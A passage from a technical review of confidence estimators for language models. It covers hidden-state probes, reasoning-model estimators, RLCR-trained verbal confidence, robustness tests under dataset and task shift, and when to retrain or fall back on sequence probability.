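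Lu's sample leaves out unsure judgements and questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so it does not show how common these conflicts are. Lu also tests simple averages, not larger probes trained for a particular task. For one model, the truth direction did work on new mathematics questions after training on mathematics.

A confidence model can learn to predict whether the language model believes an answer instead of whether the answer is true. This can happen even when the hidden states contain the information needed to tell the two apart, unlike the blind spot caused by identical features, because belief is easier to learn. Adding more ordinary examples may not help if belief and truth agree in nearly all of them. A builder can check for this problem by asking the language model to judge its own answers, then measuring the confidence model separately on the wrong answers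 that the language model accepted and the right answers that it rejected.

### Confidence models for long reasoning

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of confidence model on 347,496 written solutions from six reasoning models. They trained the confidence models on ten datasets and tested them on six others, which covered mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The table ranks nine of the confidence models by AUROC. ECE measures calibration error, so lower is better.

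| Confidence model | What it reads | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | Text of the reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | Text and its division into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | Hidden states, linked in order | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| GNN-SR-Transformer | Hidden states, with links between distant steps | 0.656 | 0.175 |
| GNN-SB-GCN | Hidden states, linked in order | 0.653 | 0.150 |
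| SFHS-Conv | Sequence of hidden states | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| TLCC-Conv | Statistics of the token logits | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| YVCE | Confidence stated by the reasoning model | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| PHSV | Hidden state of one step at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 |

The table gives little support for the persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe. ETTIN-HGA had the best calibration, and its AUROC was only 0.002 below the best, a gap far smaller than the variation between reasoning models. More importantly, no method ranked answers well. The two models that read text did slightly better than those that read hidden states, and the more complex networks did not reliably beat simpler ones.

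All the test datasets differ from the training ones, so these results do not show how much of the weakness came from the change of task. The labels may also contain errors. A language model graded the open-ended answers, and the limit of 4,096 tokens may have cut some reasoning short.

### Trained verbal confidence

A language model might still be able to learn to state its confidence well, despite YVCE's poor result. A method called RLCR trains the model with a reward of z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence the model states. Stating 0.9 gives a reward of 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. Some earlier studies found that this kind of training worked better than a separate confidence model.

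Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *When Words Fall Short*. Their estimator is a full copy of the language model with a linear output layer, fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is right, so it is much larger than a probe on frozen hidden states. With Qwen3-8B trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the estimator's AUROC was 0.757, compared with 0.596 for RLCR. Its lead was smaller on six other datasets, where it averaged 0.724 and RLCR averaged 0.646.

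Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier work missed this advantage because its estimators had overfitted. As they trained their own estimator for longer, its error on the training data kept falling, but its Brier score on the other datasets worsened from 0.184 to 0.258. RLCR's Brier score was 0.204, so whether the estimator beat it depended on when training stopped. This makes the explanation plausible but does not prove that the earlier estimators had overfitted.

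The main comparison also uses answers from two differently trained language models. When the estimator judged the same answers as RLCR, its AUROC was still 0.157 higher on HotpotQA and 0.073 higher on the other datasets, but its Brier score on those other datasets was slightly worse (0.207 against 0.204). With a Llama model trained on mathematics, both methods had an AUROC of 0.616 on other subjects. The estimator's advantage is therefore clearer in ranking than in calibration, and the ranking advantage does not hold on every new task.

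### Which changes to test

A test on a single new dataset can make a confidence model look more robust than it is. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on five levels of change. Their measure is 1 if a method rejects answers in the best possible order and 0 if it rejects them in a random order. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe is a small neural network that reads a middle layer, and sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer.

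| Training data for the probe | Short answers, probe | Short answers, sequence probability | Long answers, probe | Long answers, sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
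| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers from new datasets, only one of the supervised or hybrid methods from earlier work beat sequence probability, by just 0.02. That method scored 0.59 at the mildest level of change but −0.14 after training on one other dataset from the same task.

A builder should therefore test the estimator on a new dataset for the same task and on a different task, and report results for short and long answers separately. For code, the tests should cover both a new programming language and a new kind of programming problem. For human languages, they should include languages distant from the training languages, since *Shared Doubt* (2026) found that probes worked on languages they were not trained on, but less well as those languages differed more from the training languages.

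These tests can also reveal the importance of design choices that matter little on familiar data. In a smaller comparison by Stacey and colleagues, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 on new data, while last-layer probes fell from 0.52 to 0.06. Averaging over the answer's tokens also held up better than using its last token.

The evidence on probe size is mixed, so a builder should try both linear and larger probes. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be much less robust than small neural networks, while Srey, Wu and colleagues found in *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) that larger probes generally transferred worse.

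### When to retrain

If the confidence model no longer outperforms output confidence on the new task, a few hundred labelled answers may be enough to retrain it. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 examples produced a useful probe for a single task, and that adding more brought modest gains. The builder also needs separate examples for testing. With 250 test answers, 75 of them wrong, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of almost 0.04, so a small advantage over output confidence would be hard to confirm.

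The threshold needs new labels too, even if the ranking still works. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) moved a system from one multiple-choice exam to another and required a guarantee that its error rate would stay within a limit. With fewer than 50 labels from the new exam, the system could not accept any answers. It accepted 27.7% with 50 labels and 70.4% with 500. Adding the old exam's labels did not improve on using the new ones alone.

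More labels do not always help. When the same study moved from one set of factual questions to another, the system accepted nothing under any strategy. The study attributes this to a failure of transfer, but one strategy used only labels from the new questions, so the confidence score may have been too weak to support the guarantee on those questions.

### When to fall back on output confidence

For short answers to an unfamiliar task, sequence probability is the safer default until the builder has labels for that task. Stacey and colleagues also tested a gradual version, which gives sequence probability more weight as the hidden states move further from the training data. With Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and between 0.57 and 0.61 on new data, keeping the probe's benefit without falling below sequence probability. With Gemma, it scored slightly below sequence probability at the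 mildest level of change. Their version ranks a whole batch of answers at once, so a live system would need to compare each new answer with a fixed reference set.

Output confidence is also a reasonable way to decide which programs to test in a new programming language. But it is too weak to show whether a language model's verdict on a program is right, so an important verdict needs a real test of the program.

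Sequence probability is not a useful fallback for long answers, because it was no better than guessing even on familiar data. The probe's results depended on the grader. When a language model graded the answers, the probe's score fell from 0.33 on familiar data to between 0.08 and 0.14 on new data, which is too low to rely on. Until the builder has labels for the new task, important long answers should be reviewed by a person or verified with an external check.
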